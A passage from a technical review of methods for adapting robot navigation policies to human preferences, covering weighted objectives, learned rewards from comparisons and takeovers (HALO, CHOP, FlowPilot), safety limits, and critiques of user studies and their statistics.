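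### Comparing demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of finding the weights for a simulated robot that searches houses for an object. The robot's five objectives were saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at objects, and safety. As in the circling study, the policy took the weights as input and was trained with new random weights in every episode.

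From a demonstration, the method finds the weights that make the policy most likely to take the demonstrated actions. This is inverse reinforcement learning with at most five unknown numbers. It avoids computing Z, the difficult sum over all possible paths, because the policy already gives a probability for each action. For comparisons, the researchers fitted the weights to choices between two paths, or between two groups of paths, where all paths in a group shared the same weights. For language, they described the objectives to ChatGPT and asked it to turn a person's instruction into weights.

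Researchers measured how closely the proportions of the weights matched those chosen by experts, with 1 as a perfect match. Participants also read a scenario and chose between a path generated for it and a path generated for another scenario.

| Evidence | Answers or inputs | Match with expert weights | Intended path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Pairs of single paths | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
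| Pairs of groups, two paths each | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Pairs of groups, five paths each | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Language instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

Groups of two gave the best results. Differences between objectives are easier to see in several examples than in one. Comparing groups required fewer answers but no less viewing time, because people had to look at 100 paths in total with all three comparison methods.

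The other results are weaker than they look. If the experts had divided the weight equally between two objectives, giving all five the same weight would score 0.63, slightly more than the language method's average. Even with the best method, participants picked a path other than the intended one 35% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. The weights clearly changed the robot's average behaviour, but people could not reliably see the change in a single path.

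### Weights that depend on the room

A person may want the robot to hurry through an empty corridor but keep its distance in a kitchen. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, turn such requests into weights in three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the camera image, including the room type, lighting, objects and whether anyone is present.
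2. A language model turns the user's feedback into a written rule, such as one about keeping away from people in the kitchen. It can add, change or delete stored rules.
3. A language model selects the rules that fit the current scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

The language models only change the weights of a policy that has already learned to drive and do not steer the robot. This keeps the rules readable and lets the user correct them.

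The accuracy of the weights depended heavily on the language model. In 27 scenes, the researchers compared the weights with ones they had set by hand at 0, 0.5 or 1. The average error was 0.10 for the best model and 0.44 for the worst, which is almost the full step between two levels. Twenty-four participants rated how easy it was to interpret the rules written by two of the models, and both models averaged above 6 out of 7. The participants did not see the robot drive with the resulting weights, so the scores don't measure whether it behaved as they had asked.

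In separate tests, a Toyota Human Support Robot drove five times under each instruction in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. Asking for more distance increased its average distance from a person in all three places, but also had a side effect in the kitchen. The last column estimates trip duration by dividing average path length by average speed.

| Instruction in the kitchen | Distance from person | Path length | Speed | Approximate time |
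|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 m | 3.26 m | 0.24 m/s | 14 s |
| Keep away from people | 2.01 m | 3.88 m | 0.09 m/s | 43 s |
| Be efficient | 1.94 m | 2.96 m | 0.09 m/s | 33 s |

Sethuraman and colleagues count the efficiency instruction as a success because it produced the shortest path. But the trip took more than twice as long as without any instruction. A user in a hurry who asked for efficiency would have been disappointed. The engineer should therefore check every measure that users might care about, not only the one a weight is supposed to control.

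The system is also slow, taking about 19 seconds on average to describe the scene (9.6 seconds), update the rules (5.9) and calculate the weights (3.3). Trips without instructions lasted only about 12 to 14 seconds, so the robot could have arrived before new feedback took effect. Until then, the policy still avoids collisions but uses the old weights. The researchers also warn that the vision model may report a person who isn't there, or miss one who is, and so change the weights unexpectedly.

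Sudden weight changes are a problem for any robot that adjusts how it weights its own objectives. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose weights change less often than its driving commands. During training, a penalty proportional to the squared change in the weights also discourages jumps. Moving all the weight from one objective to another at once adds a penalty of 2 units, while moving it in four equal steps adds a total of 0.5. The penalty is smaller when the robot's posture or commands change quickly, so that the robot can still react. A navigation robot could use the same approach, but it should respond immediately when a person appears and return slowly to its old weights after they leave.

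### When no weighting is right

Adjusting weights helps only if the reward contains the right terms. Suppose a designer rewards progress and penalises time and closeness to people, and the robot waits in a doorway for its next job. No setting of these weights accounts for the people who will need to get through.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a learned correction to the designer's reward instead. They train a policy on the current reward and have people compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which could be older or simpler. A neural network then learns a correction from the comparisons, and the process repeats with the corrected reward.

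Suppose the designer's reward gives 10 points to a path that cuts between two people in conversation and 9 to a reference path that goes round them. If people choose the path round them 80% of the time, it must score 1.39 points more under the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap must change by 2.39 points. The correction could raise the reward for going round or lower the reward for cutting through. The method favours lowering the reward for cutting through by penalising corrections to the preferred path, because most faulty rewards overvalue something bad. It also discourages corrections where the designer's reward already predicts people's choices. Both effects weaken during training, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

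The method was tested on four simulated tasks: pandemic policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In the traffic task, rewarding average speed had led self-driving cars to block a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. Overall, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, usually with fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It worked even with a random reference policy. However, software rather than people made the comparisons, using the true reward, and none of the tasks involved a robot moving among pedestrians. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

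If people disagree about how much space the robot should leave, the engineer should let them adjust a weight. If nearly everyone objects to the same manoeuvre whatever the weight, the reward is missing something, and a correction for all users makes more sense. This correction should not change the collision penalty, because a few misleading answers could weaken it.

### What users should not be able to turn down

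Collision avoidance should not be adjustable, so the circling study gives it a fixed weight. But the reward still allows the robot to trade collision risk for speed. With full efficiency weight, each step subtracts 10 points, the same as the expected penalty from a 1% chance of a 1,000-point collision. Ignoring what the robot could still earn afterwards, a policy that maximised this reward perfectly would accept a collision risk one percentage point higher if doing so saved more than a fifth of a second. The trained policy nevertheless had no collisions in its 3,300 standard tests.

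Choi and colleagues set a safety limit outside the reward, stopping the robot whenever the estimated time to a collision falls below one second, regardless of how the seven adjustable numbers are set. The estimate uses the robot's commanded velocity and the current position of each obstacle, so it may be too long when somebody is walking towards the robot. If the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards a person 0.6 metres away, the estimate is 1.2 seconds and the robot keeps going. If that person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second, the actual time is about 0.3 seconds. The estimate should therefore account for people's movement. Marta also develops safety shields, which constrain what a policy may do, from human feedback, including for social navigation.

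The robot also needs a minimum distance from people, because the user who chooses the weights may not be the person the robot passes. A nurse in a hurry could choose full efficiency, and the robot could then brush past a patient's bed. Users should be able to ask for more clearance or a lower speed near people, but not for less clearance or a higher speed than bystanders find acceptable. A minimum distance would also limit the harm if a vision model failed to detect someone.

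Hwang and colleagues do not let users adjust the priority of reaching the goal, because they consider success a default expectation. The success rate still changed with the other weights, from 50% of runs when safety had priority to 68% when exploring the house did. Preventing users from adjusting an objective therefore doesn't protect it, and the engineer has to measure success at the extremes of every weight. But a robot that fails to arrive is usually less harmful than one that forces its way through a crowd, so users should always be able to make the robot wait or abandon the trip.

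## Adapting camera-based navigation policies to human choices

Most of the policies described so far receive the positions of the goal and nearby people as numbers, but a delivery robot on a pavement may have only a camera and a rough GPS position. Researchers therefore pretrain large neural networks on recorded driving so that they turn the latest images and a goal into a path for the next few seconds. A simple controller follows that path while the network predicts the next one.

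Because the policy is pretrained by imitation, it also learns the faults in the recordings, such as joystick delays. Each image is paired with only one recorded path, even where several were possible and another would have been safer. People can provide the missing information by judging alternatives to the recorded driving, or by taking over when the robot makes a mistake.

### HALO: from five answers to a ranking

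Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, learn a reward from yes/no answers. An annotator sees a camera image and the driver's action at that moment, and answers five questions:

1. Could the robot turn left?
2. Could it turn right?
3. Could it slow down?
4. Could it speed up?
5. Is it in danger or driving badly?

The annotator can keep the same answers for the following images until something relevant changes, such as a pedestrian coming into view.

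Software then ranks 25 actions, which combine five speeds with five turning rates around the driver's own. An action's score falls with its distance from the driver's action, and a "temperature" sets how quickly. With a temperature of 0.2 metres per second, driving 0.2 metres per second slower than the driver cuts the score to 37%. With a temperature of 1, it cuts the score only to 82%. If the annotator favours left turns, the software adjusts the temperature so that they receive at least 95% of the total score. (The printed formula uses one temperature for both sides, which could not favour either, so the software presumably has one for each.)

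The driver's action ranks first unless the annotator reports danger. In that case, a corrective action, usually slower and with a sharp turn, ranks first instead. The printed formula makes all scores negative in dangerous scenes, so a reimplementation that sorts by those scores would put the corrective action last.

Five answers contain far less information than a ranking of 25 actions, so most of the order comes from the assumption that actions close to the driver's are better. HALO therefore still learns largely by imitation. The questions are also about what the robot could do, and people may not want it to go left just because there is free space there.

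### The Plackett–Luce model

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a choice between two options. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three actions with rewards a, b and c, the probability of ranking them in that order is

P = exp(a) ÷ [exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)] × exp(b) ÷ [exp(b) + exp(c)]

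Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, and the ranking puts slowing down and bearing left first, slowing down without turning second, and driving straight on at full speed last. If the reward model gives these actions 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 67% and the second, between the remaining two actions, has a probability of 73%, so the whole ranking has a probability of 49%. The loss is −ln 0.49, or about 0.72. A model that gave all three actions the same reward would have a loss of 1.79, because each of the six possible orders would be equally likely.

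Ranking 25 actions takes 24 such choices, while comparing every pair would take 300. But like the noise rankings in D-REX, the ranking does not show how much better one action is than the next. Seneviratne and colleagues therefore add a term that makes differences in reward grow in proportion to differences between actions. Another term fits the reward to the original scores.

The reward network scores an action from a single image. Software marks the strip of ground the robot would drive over, and the network uses this mark to weight parts of the image. What lies in the robot's path can therefore affect the score more than what lies off to the side.

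### Using HALO's reward in training and planning

The reward does not depend on the goal, so the engineer has to add terms for reaching it:

total reward = 0.2 × learned reward − 0.2 × distance to goal − heading error

One point of learned reward therefore offsets one metre of distance to the goal. If the heading error is in radians, one point offsets only about 11 degrees of error, so the robot needs a fairly strong learned reward to turn away from the goal.

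Seneviratne and colleagues used the learned reward in two ways. First, they trained a policy offline, adjusting it using only recorded driving, as Chen and colleagues did with rule-generated labels. Second, they added the reward to the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), where it replaced the usual penalty for nearby obstacles. DWA is a standard planner that simulates various speeds and turning rates one second ahead and picks the best-scoring combination.

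The training data came from 25 SCAND recordings (about 107,000 images) and 116 new recordings (about 33,000 images). About 100 of the new recordings stop just before the robot would have hit something or driven unsafely, and SCAND contains very few such examples.

The researchers tested the resulting policies on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot absent from the training data. The table shows how many of ten runs reached the goal without a collision. VANP is an earlier camera-based method, and IQL and TD3-BC are offline learning algorithms.

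| Method | Crossing with pedestrians | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| VANP | 6 | 6 | not reported |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| HALO reward, IQL | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| HALO reward in DWA | 7 | 7 | 4 |

HALO's clearest advantage was in the hallway, where the laser scanner failed to detect the glass. In the other two places, the ordinary planner reached the goal at least as often as any version of HALO. The paper's summary reports 33.3% more successes than earlier camera-based methods, 12.9% shorter paths and a 26.6% smaller Fréchet distance to a human driver's path. All three figures match the comparison with VANP at the crossing, where 33.3% means eight successes instead of six. The IQL version of HALO produced the first two figures, and the planner version produced the third.

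Path length is also a poor measure when many runs fail, because the average includes failed runs. The policy trained with TD3-BC on the hand-written reward had the shortest paths in low light, at 0.21 times the human driver's length, but never reached the goal.

The choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as the reward. With TD3-BC, the same learned reward led to one success in ten at the crossing and in the hallway. Seneviratne and colleagues also report that saved versions of the model had different strengths, such as driving outdoors or avoiding people indoors, which they could identify only by testing them on the robot. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once it left the camera's view. A reward that scores single images does little to train the policy to remember what is out of view. The robot also misjudged its own width, which the researchers attribute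 to training on robots of different sizes.

### CHOP: comparing four paths for one image

In *CHOP*, several of the same researchers asked people about whole paths. For each SCAND image, they prepared four candidates:

- the path the robot took
- the same path rotated to the left
- the same path rotated to the right
- a path that follows a person's advice to keep further left, further right or neither, and is longer or shorter than the original.

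Annotators saw two candidate paths at a time, drawn on the camera image, and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Four candidates make six pairs, so 187,920 images produced 1,127,520 comparisons. There are six images for every second of SCAND's 8.7 hours, so neighbouring images must look almost identical and far fewer of the judgements are independent. Labelling every pair separately would still take about 940 hours at three seconds each, and two of the eight annotators labelled each scene.

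The two annotators agreed 79.3% of the time. The reward model, which the researchers fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, predicted 87.7% of choices in the validation data and 83.0% in recordings held out for testing. The model's accuracy is higher than the annotators' agreement probably because the two figures measure different things. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.72. Together with 79.3% agreement, this implies that the annotators would agree 26% of the time by chance. Chance agreement would be 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four, so the agreement figure probably includes the answers "both bad" and "no preference", which the researchers removed before fitting the reward model. The model had to predict only the pairs with a clear choice, which are easier.

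### Copying the winner or following a reward

The researchers used the comparisons to adapt three pretrained policies: GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. The simpler method, CHOP-SFT, trains the policy to copy the candidate path that won the most comparisons for each image. This is behaviour cloning with a better target. The training doesn't use information about how narrowly that path won or what was wrong with the others. Like other behaviour cloning, it can also average conflicting choices, such as when people prefer passing a pedestrian on the left in some images and on the right in similar ones.

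CHOP-RFT uses the learned reward instead. The policy proposes a path, the frozen reward model scores it, and training shifts the path in the direction that raises the score. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

loss = −(reward of the new path) + β × (distance from the original policy's path)

The distance is half the average squared gap between matching points on the two paths. Suppose moving the whole path to the left raises the reward by 0.6 per metre. A shift of s metres then changes the loss by −0.6 × s + β × s² ÷ 2, which is lowest at s = 0.6 ÷ β. With β = 1 the path moves 60 centimetres, and with β = 3 it moves 20 centimetres.

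This pull towards the original policy limits the damage from errors in the reward and keeps the robot heading for its goal. The reward model takes only the image and the path as inputs, so if β were zero, the best path for a given image would be the same whatever the goal. An engineer who lowers β to get stronger corrections should therefore check that the robot still turns at the right junctions.

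Unlike copying, this method does not favour the average of two good paths, provided that the reward model has learned to give a low score to a path through the pedestrian. It can also find paths better than all four candidates, but it can exploit errors in the reward model, as the robot arms in Tien and colleagues' experiments did.

### What changed on recordings and on a real robot

On the held-out recordings, copying the winning path reduced near-collisions by an average of 49.7% across the three policies, and training on the reward reduced them by 53.1%. A near-collision is a predicted path that comes within one robot width of an obstacle. Average clearance rose by 19.8% with copying and 23.3% with the reward. ViNT improved least, with 26% fewer near-collisions with copying and 33% fewer with the reward.

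The researchers also report that the predicted paths were 45.1% and 53.3% closer to the ones annotators preferred. This is weaker evidence, because CHOP-SFT trains the policy to copy the preferred path. The results show that this copying carries over to new recordings, but they don't show better driving. Clearance is measured with a laser scanner, so it depends less on the labels. However, shorter paths stay nearer to the robot and are less likely to meet an obstacle, so part of the clearance improvement may come from policies that plan to stop.

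It is also unclear how the baselines were trained. The current version of *CHOP* describes them as policies trained further on SCAND's recorded paths, which would make the comparison fair. An earlier version gives identical baseline figures but describes the baselines as the pretrained policies without further training. If the earlier description is correct, some of the improvement may come simply from training on SCAND images rather than from people's choices.

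In the real-world test, a four-legged Vision60 robot moved through three indoor scenes. In the first, a person walked towards it in an open space. The second was a corridor with glass on one side and pillars on the other. The third was a narrow passage between desks, where two people approached in turn. Each of the three policies had three versions, and each version ran five times in every scene, for a total of 135 runs.

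| Change from the baseline | Copying the winner | Training on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | +28.9 percentage points | +35.6 percentage points |
| Collisions and interventions | −46.4% | −80.1% |
| Closest distance to an obstacle | +6.8% | +16.0% |
| Share of the path completed | +38.7% | +42.9% |

Each version had 45 runs in total, so the success figures correspond to 13 and 16 more successes than the baseline. Both improvements are large, but the three-run difference between the methods is too small to show that one reaches the goal more often. Training on the reward reduced collisions more, which is better evidence in its favor. With ViNT, copying the winner increased collisions in both narrower scenes.

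In the real-world data, OmniVLA trained on the reward has a success rate of 40% in the open-space scene but an average path completion of 0.20. These figures cannot both be right, because two successful runs out of five already give an average of about 0.40, even if the other three never move. The error remains in the version from November 2026 and affects the averages above. If the success rate is wrong and only one run succeeded, the 35.6 points fall to 33.3. If the completion figure is wrong, the true improvement in path completion is larger than 42.9%. Neither correction would change the overall result.

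The comparisons also taught the robot to stop for people. SCAND's drivers seldom did this, so a policy that only copied the recordings would have had very few examples of it. Annotators often preferred stopping in crowded or unclear scenes, and in the two narrower scenes, adapted policies sometimes stopped and waited where the baselines had collided.

### FlowPilot: learning from takeovers

HALO and CHOP use images from human driving, which show few of the situations that a policy encounters when it drives. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects corrections while its policy, FlowPilot, drives a real robot on pavements. An operator watches the camera image and the planned path, and takes over with a joystick when the plan looks unsafe or inconsiderate. Each takeover gives a pair in which the operator's path is preferred and the policy's is rejected. The researchers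 train the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward model.

The researchers first trained the policy on SideWalks-300, a dataset of 48,508 recordings, totaling 300 hours, of remote operators driving 281 robots in different cities. From half a second of video and a GPS goal, the policy predicts a path for the next four seconds. It chooses one of 64 typical paths, called anchors, and adjusts it to fit the scene. Because left and right paths are separate anchors, the policy can consider both without averaging them. During training, the researchers hid the goal 90% of the time so that the policy would not head straight for it.

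Training on takeovers changes the choice of anchor and the adjustment separately. For the choice, suppose the operator's path is closest to an anchor with probability p⁺ and the rejected path to one with probability p⁻. The loss is

loss = −ln [p⁺ᵝ ÷ (p⁺ᵝ + p⁻ᵝ)]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of exponentiated rewards, an approach from direct preference optimisation for language models. With β = 1, a policy that assigns a probability of 20% to the operator's anchor and 60% to its own has a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If training changes these probabilities to 50% and 30%, the loss falls to 0.47.

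The adjustment loss pulls the path towards the operator's. It does not push the path away from the rejected one, because nothing would limit that push. If the loss fell with the squared distance from the rejected path, a path 10 metres away would score a hundred times better than one 1 metre away, though both might be useless. Pushing away would also affect good paths nearby. For example, if the robot planned to pass a pushchair at 30 centimetres and the operator wanted 60, the best path would be very close to the rejected one. He and colleagues therefore pull the rejected option back towards its unadjusted anchor. Other terms keep the choice of anchor and the adjustment close to those of the original policy, and training still includes the original imitation loss.

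Small corrections may still cause difficulty. If the operator's path and the rejected path belong to the same anchor, p⁺ and p⁻ are equal and the choice loss has no effect. The adjustment is then pulled towards both the operator's path and the anchor, which may weaken the correction.

### How much the rejected paths contribute

He and colleagues compared ways of using takeovers in simulation, where software played the operator. They tested each one in 300 trials on 20-metre stretches of pavement with obstacles. They then repeated the test with two robots whose cameras and movement differed from those in the training data. HG-DAgger is an earlier method that copies what the operator does during takeovers.

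| Successful trials | Standard robot | First altered robot | Second altered robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 42% | 29% | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| FlowPilot, no pull to the original policy | 29% | 21% | 26% |
| Full FlowPilot | 55% | 44% | 35% |

For each robot, all the versions trained on takeovers used the same amount of data. Without the pull towards the original policy, training on pairs did about as well as copying the operator, and on the standard robot it made the policy worse than no correction, so the pull is essential. The researchers did not test a version that copied the operator and kept the pull, so it is unclear how much the rejected paths add.

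Success rates rose, but the way the robots failed also changed. On the second altered robot, collisions rose from 21% to 49% of trials. The original policy usually ran out of time on this robot, while the full version never did, presumably because it kept moving where the original got stuck. On the standard robot, trials that ended off the pavement rose from 1% to 14%. An engineer should therefore compare the types of failure as well as their total.

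### The two intervention measures on real pavements

For the real-world version, the researchers used about 13,000 images from takeovers, along with simulated ones. At the 20 images per second of the original recordings, 13,000 images amount to only 11 minutes. They then tested the policy on 16 routes with a total length of about 2.8 kilometres, using two measures:

- The intervention rate is the share of the distance driven under the operator's control. It fell from 0.020 to 0.012, or by 40%.
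- The normalised intervention rate is the number of takeovers divided by the distance travelled. It fell from 0.073 to 0.035, or by 52%.

If each version drove every route once, the first result means the operator drove about 34 metres instead of 56. The second is harder to interpret because the paper does not give the unit of distance. The measure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who counted interventions per 100 metres. The 52% reduction would mean one takeover instead of two with that unit, but about 10 instead of 20 with a unit of 10 metres. The larger counts would be stronger evidence and fit better with takeovers lasting a few metres each. In another test over 17.8 kilometres at dusk and at night, the adapted policy again had lower rates on both measures.

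The operator's judgement also determines both measures. An operator who knows which version is driving may wait longer before taking over from the one they trust. The adapted policy still failed in some crowded places. It stopped in a narrow gap between pedestrians and another robot, and at a crossing where a pedestrian did not move. In both cases it waited until someone intervened.

A takeover may also come after the mistake, because operators, like joystick drivers, take time to react. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore labels the last few actions before each takeover as undesirable. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate preference model on the takeovers to steer the policy's actions while the robot runs. An engineer could switch this model off if it caused trouble, whereas FlowPilot's corrections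 become part of the policy.

### Choosing between the three methods

| | HALO | CHOP | FlowPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | Five yes/no answers per image, reusable while the scene stays the same | Six comparisons per image, plus advice on which side to take | Watching the robot drive and taking over |
| Driving while people give labels | None | None | On real pavements, with an operator ready to stop the robot |
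| What it can correct | The next speed and turn | The short path, including when to stop | Mistakes the policy makes on that particular robot |
| What it tends to miss | Dangers outside the current image | Situations human drivers never got into | Rare mistakes, and ones the operator does not notice |

Most of the FlowPilot operator's time produces no labels, although collecting them appears to take the least extra work because the operator has to be there anyway. If the operator controls the robot for 2% of the time, collecting 11 minutes of takeovers takes about nine hours of supervised driving. As the policy improves, each new correction takes longer to collect. With CHOP, the work per image stays the same however good the policy is, and the engineer can reduce it by labelling fewer neighbouring images.

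Labelling recordings is safer for bystanders while people give their answers, but a policy adapted on recordings has never driven with its new behaviour. Its first runs therefore need the same speed limits and supervision as FlowPilot's.

If a robot already has hours of recordings, it makes sense to compare paths first, especially in scenes where the drivers should have stopped or left more room. The engineer can then supervise the adapted policy on the robot that will use it and train on the takeovers. HALO's questions are more useful when the robot has a conventional planner that needs a better measure of obstacles, for example in a building with a lot of glass. The lidar penalty should then stay alongside the learned reward, because the camera and the laser scanner fail in different places.

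## Testing whether people find the behaviour they expect

The tests of HALO, CHOP and FlowPilot on real robots counted arrivals, collisions and takeovers. A robot can improve on all of these and still pass people on the side they dislike. Researchers have to ask people to find out whether they get the behaviour they wanted, and few studies of learned navigation include such questions.

### Five claims that need different evidence

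When researchers write that a robot has learned people's preferences, they may mean any of five things:

1. **The robot reproduces the demonstration.** The evidence is the distance between the robot's path and the demonstrator's in scenes left out of training. The robot's path should also be closer to its own demonstrator's path than to other people's.
2. **The reward predicts people's choices.** This needs answers from people and scenes that the reward model has not seen.
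3. **Clearance or smoothness improves.** Simulated runs can show this, provided that the researchers retrain the policy several times to see how much the result varies by chance. They also need evidence that people want the change.
4. **People rate the robot higher.** This needs judges who do not know which policy is driving, and an alternative good enough to be worth beating.
5. **The person who taught the robot recognises their own preference.** The teacher has to compare the robot with one that somebody else taught.

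None of these guarantees the others. Suppose a person demonstrates passing on their left at 2 metres, but the trained robot passes on their right at 2.5 metres. The robot leaves more clearance, and strangers may well rate it highly, but it has not reproduced the demonstration and its teacher may be annoyed. Accurate prediction does not guarantee good behaviour either, as the failures of Tien and colleagues' robot arms showed.

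### Strangers' ratings of the SCAND policy

In an indoor test with fourteen people, Karnan and colleagues ran a Spot robot on the policy they had cloned from SCAND's drivers. In one scenario, the participant stood still in the robot's way, halfway along a 10-metre route. In the other, the robot and the participant started 10 metres apart, facing each other, and swapped places. Each participant encountered the robot running the cloned policy and running move_base, a standard planner, in random order. They then rated from 1 to 5 how safe they felt and how "socially compliant" the robot was, which the researchers explained as how considerate it was of their presence.

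| Question | Cloned policy | Standard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Social compliance | 4.39 | 2.86 |
| Feeling of safety | 4.71 | 2.89 |

The paper calls both differences statistically significant, but its test seems to treat ratings from the same person as independent. Fourteen people each rated two planners in two scenarios, giving 56 ratings per question. The test's 55 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent ratings it assumes, is consistent with all 56 being counted separately. The published averages and standard deviations also reproduce the test results only with about 28 ratings per planner. Counting the ratings this way is a flaw because each person's four ratings are likely to be related. Somebody who dislikes robots, for example, will tend to give low ratings every time.

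The usual remedy is to calculate one difference per person and test those fourteen numbers. This requires the individual ratings, but the published figures are enough to work out the most the result could weaken. The differences would vary most if the people who liked the cloned policy best also liked the planner least. Even then, the chance of seeing differences this large without a real preference would be about 1% or lower for both questions, so the flaw does not overturn the result, though it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

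The choice of baseline limits the result more. Karnan and colleagues say they expected the cloned policy to beat move_base because move_base is not designed to be considerate. Karnan's later hybrid of cloning and conventional planning would be a stronger baseline. The ratings also come from strangers rather than SCAND's four drivers, so they cannot show whether those drivers would have recognised their own driving. People can feel safe around a robot that is not safe, and fourteen people meeting a robot a few times is too little data to establish a collision rate.

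### Ratings from people who taught the robot

The study with paths drawn in virtual reality comes closest to testing recognition. After training a policy on each participant's demonstrations, de Heuvel and colleagues invited all 24 participants back. In virtual reality, each participant watched three robots drive past them in two environments, from four positions in each. The first robot used a planner with a hand-written social cost, the second the Dynamic Window Approach, and the third the participant's own trained policy. Participants did not know which robot used which method.

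The 24 participants rated comfort, unpleasant closeness and preference, and the personalised policy did significantly better on all three. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test used here takes one difference per person, which avoids the problem in the SCAND analysis. Its z statistic was between 4.0 and 4.3 for every comparison with the personalised policy. That is near the maximum possible with 24 people, so very few of them can have rated their own policy lower than either planner.

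The same participants then saw their policy on a real robot and gave it 4.5 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for reflecting their preferences. They had no other robot to compare it with, and people who know they have taught a robot may be inclined to think it drives the way they wanted.

The virtual-reality comparison has two weaknesses. The personalised robot always came last, and the paper acknowledges that this order may have affected the ratings. More importantly, the other two robots used generic planners that had not learned from anyone. The personalised policies took longer paths and stayed further from the person than both planners. Participants may simply have liked the extra room, and a robot trained on a stranger's demonstrations might have scored just as well. De Heuvel's thesis says users reported that their preferences were better reflected, which is true in comparison with the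 two generic planners.

A stronger test would need no new training. Each participant would watch their own policy and another participant's in the same scene, in random order, and say which robot drove more like the one they had taught. If they picked their own only half the time, the policies would not be recognisably personal. The shapes of the demonstrated paths varied a lot between participants, so there should have been differences to recognise. Adding a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations to the comparison would show whether personal training is worth the effort.

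Recognising a behaviour also differs from liking it. In a study by Basu and colleagues, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Researchers should therefore ask separately which robot behaves more like the demonstration and which one the person would rather have.

Some studies cannot test whether people find the behaviour they expect. In their follow-up with a depth camera, de Heuvel and colleagues recorded the demonstrations themselves. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), the D-REX study of the robot that circles a person, used a scripted demonstration and no human judges. Its Fréchet distances measure how closely the robot followed the script, but nobody had asked for that pattern.

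### Walking among robots trained on comparisons

Wang and colleagues had ten people, eight men and two women with an average age of 21.9, walk around a 23 by 16 metre open space with a robot. The robot used one of three policies: FAPL, FAPL without hybrid experience, or SARL with its hand-written reward. Each of the two groups of participants tested each policy in three scenarios, for 18 tests in total. The order was random, and participants did not know which policy was active. After each test, they rated comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

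The researchers split participants into those who had been within 0.6 metres of the robot for more than two seconds and those who had not. Among those who had been close, FAPL scored visibly higher on both questions. Among the others, it had little advantage in comfort, which the researchers attribute to these participants having too little contact with the robot to judge. The paper shows the scores only in a chart and reports no significance test.

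Splitting participants in this way makes sense, but it can bias the comparison because the robot's driving affects who ends up close to it. Suppose the robot crowds eight people under one policy and only two under another, and those two had walked up to it out of curiosity. We would then be comparing eight people who had no choice about being near the robot with two who wanted to be near it. Reporting everyone's ratings alongside the split would reveal such a problem.

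In the interviews, one participant liked FAPL because it turned aside before it got close. Another liked that it hardly ever stopped suddenly, while a third found SARL's abrupt stops annoying. Some of those stops may have happened because the researchers, as a hardware precaution, made the robot stop whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. A policy that often commands such turns is partly responsible for the stops, but participants were judging the policy and the precaution together.

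*NaviSTAR* (2023) describes a similar test in which eight participants, seven of them men, rated four policies in a hidden, random order. More than ten supervisors had supplied 5,000 comparisons for training. The researchers added each participant's two ratings and multiplied the sum by ten. This hides trade-offs, because a robot rated 5 and 1 gets 60 points, the same as one rated 3 and 3.

Marta and colleagues collected comparisons for training in their user study, but they mention no ratings of the trained robot in their abstract. Such comparisons show which of the offered paths people chose, and the trained robot may drive differently from all of them.

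*Look Further* (2026) studied what people want from such encounters, using a delivery robot for residential buildings. Participants significantly preferred the robot to react well in advance when it approached them head-on. Some, however, wanted it to keep moving smoothly without any early manoeuvre, and gave way to it themselves. One participant worried that a robot that swung wide to avoid people might suddenly come at them from the side. FAPL's early turns would presumably please most of these participants and bother the rest.

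### What people want the robot to change

Most evaluations in simulation measure clearance, but people may mind other things more. Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024), in *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, had twelve people with design experience walk through narrow indoor pathways while a trained operator steered a robot through a hidden routine of at least 21 different actions over six encounters. Participants pressed a button whenever they found the robot's behaviour inappropriate, then watched the video and explained why.

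Participants reported 139 instances. In 59, the robot was blocking their way, and in 48 it was accelerating at the wrong moment. Only 5 were about the robot being too close. When participants mentioned speed, they usually complained that the robot was too slow or standing still. A robot that stops to keep its distance could therefore improve its clearance figures but annoy people more by blocking their path.

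These proportions would probably differ elsewhere. The pathways were only 0.8 to 1.2 metres wide, so participants had to accept a robot nearby, and the operator's script determined how often the robot blocked or accelerated. The study still shows that measuring only distance can miss most of what people object to in a narrow space.

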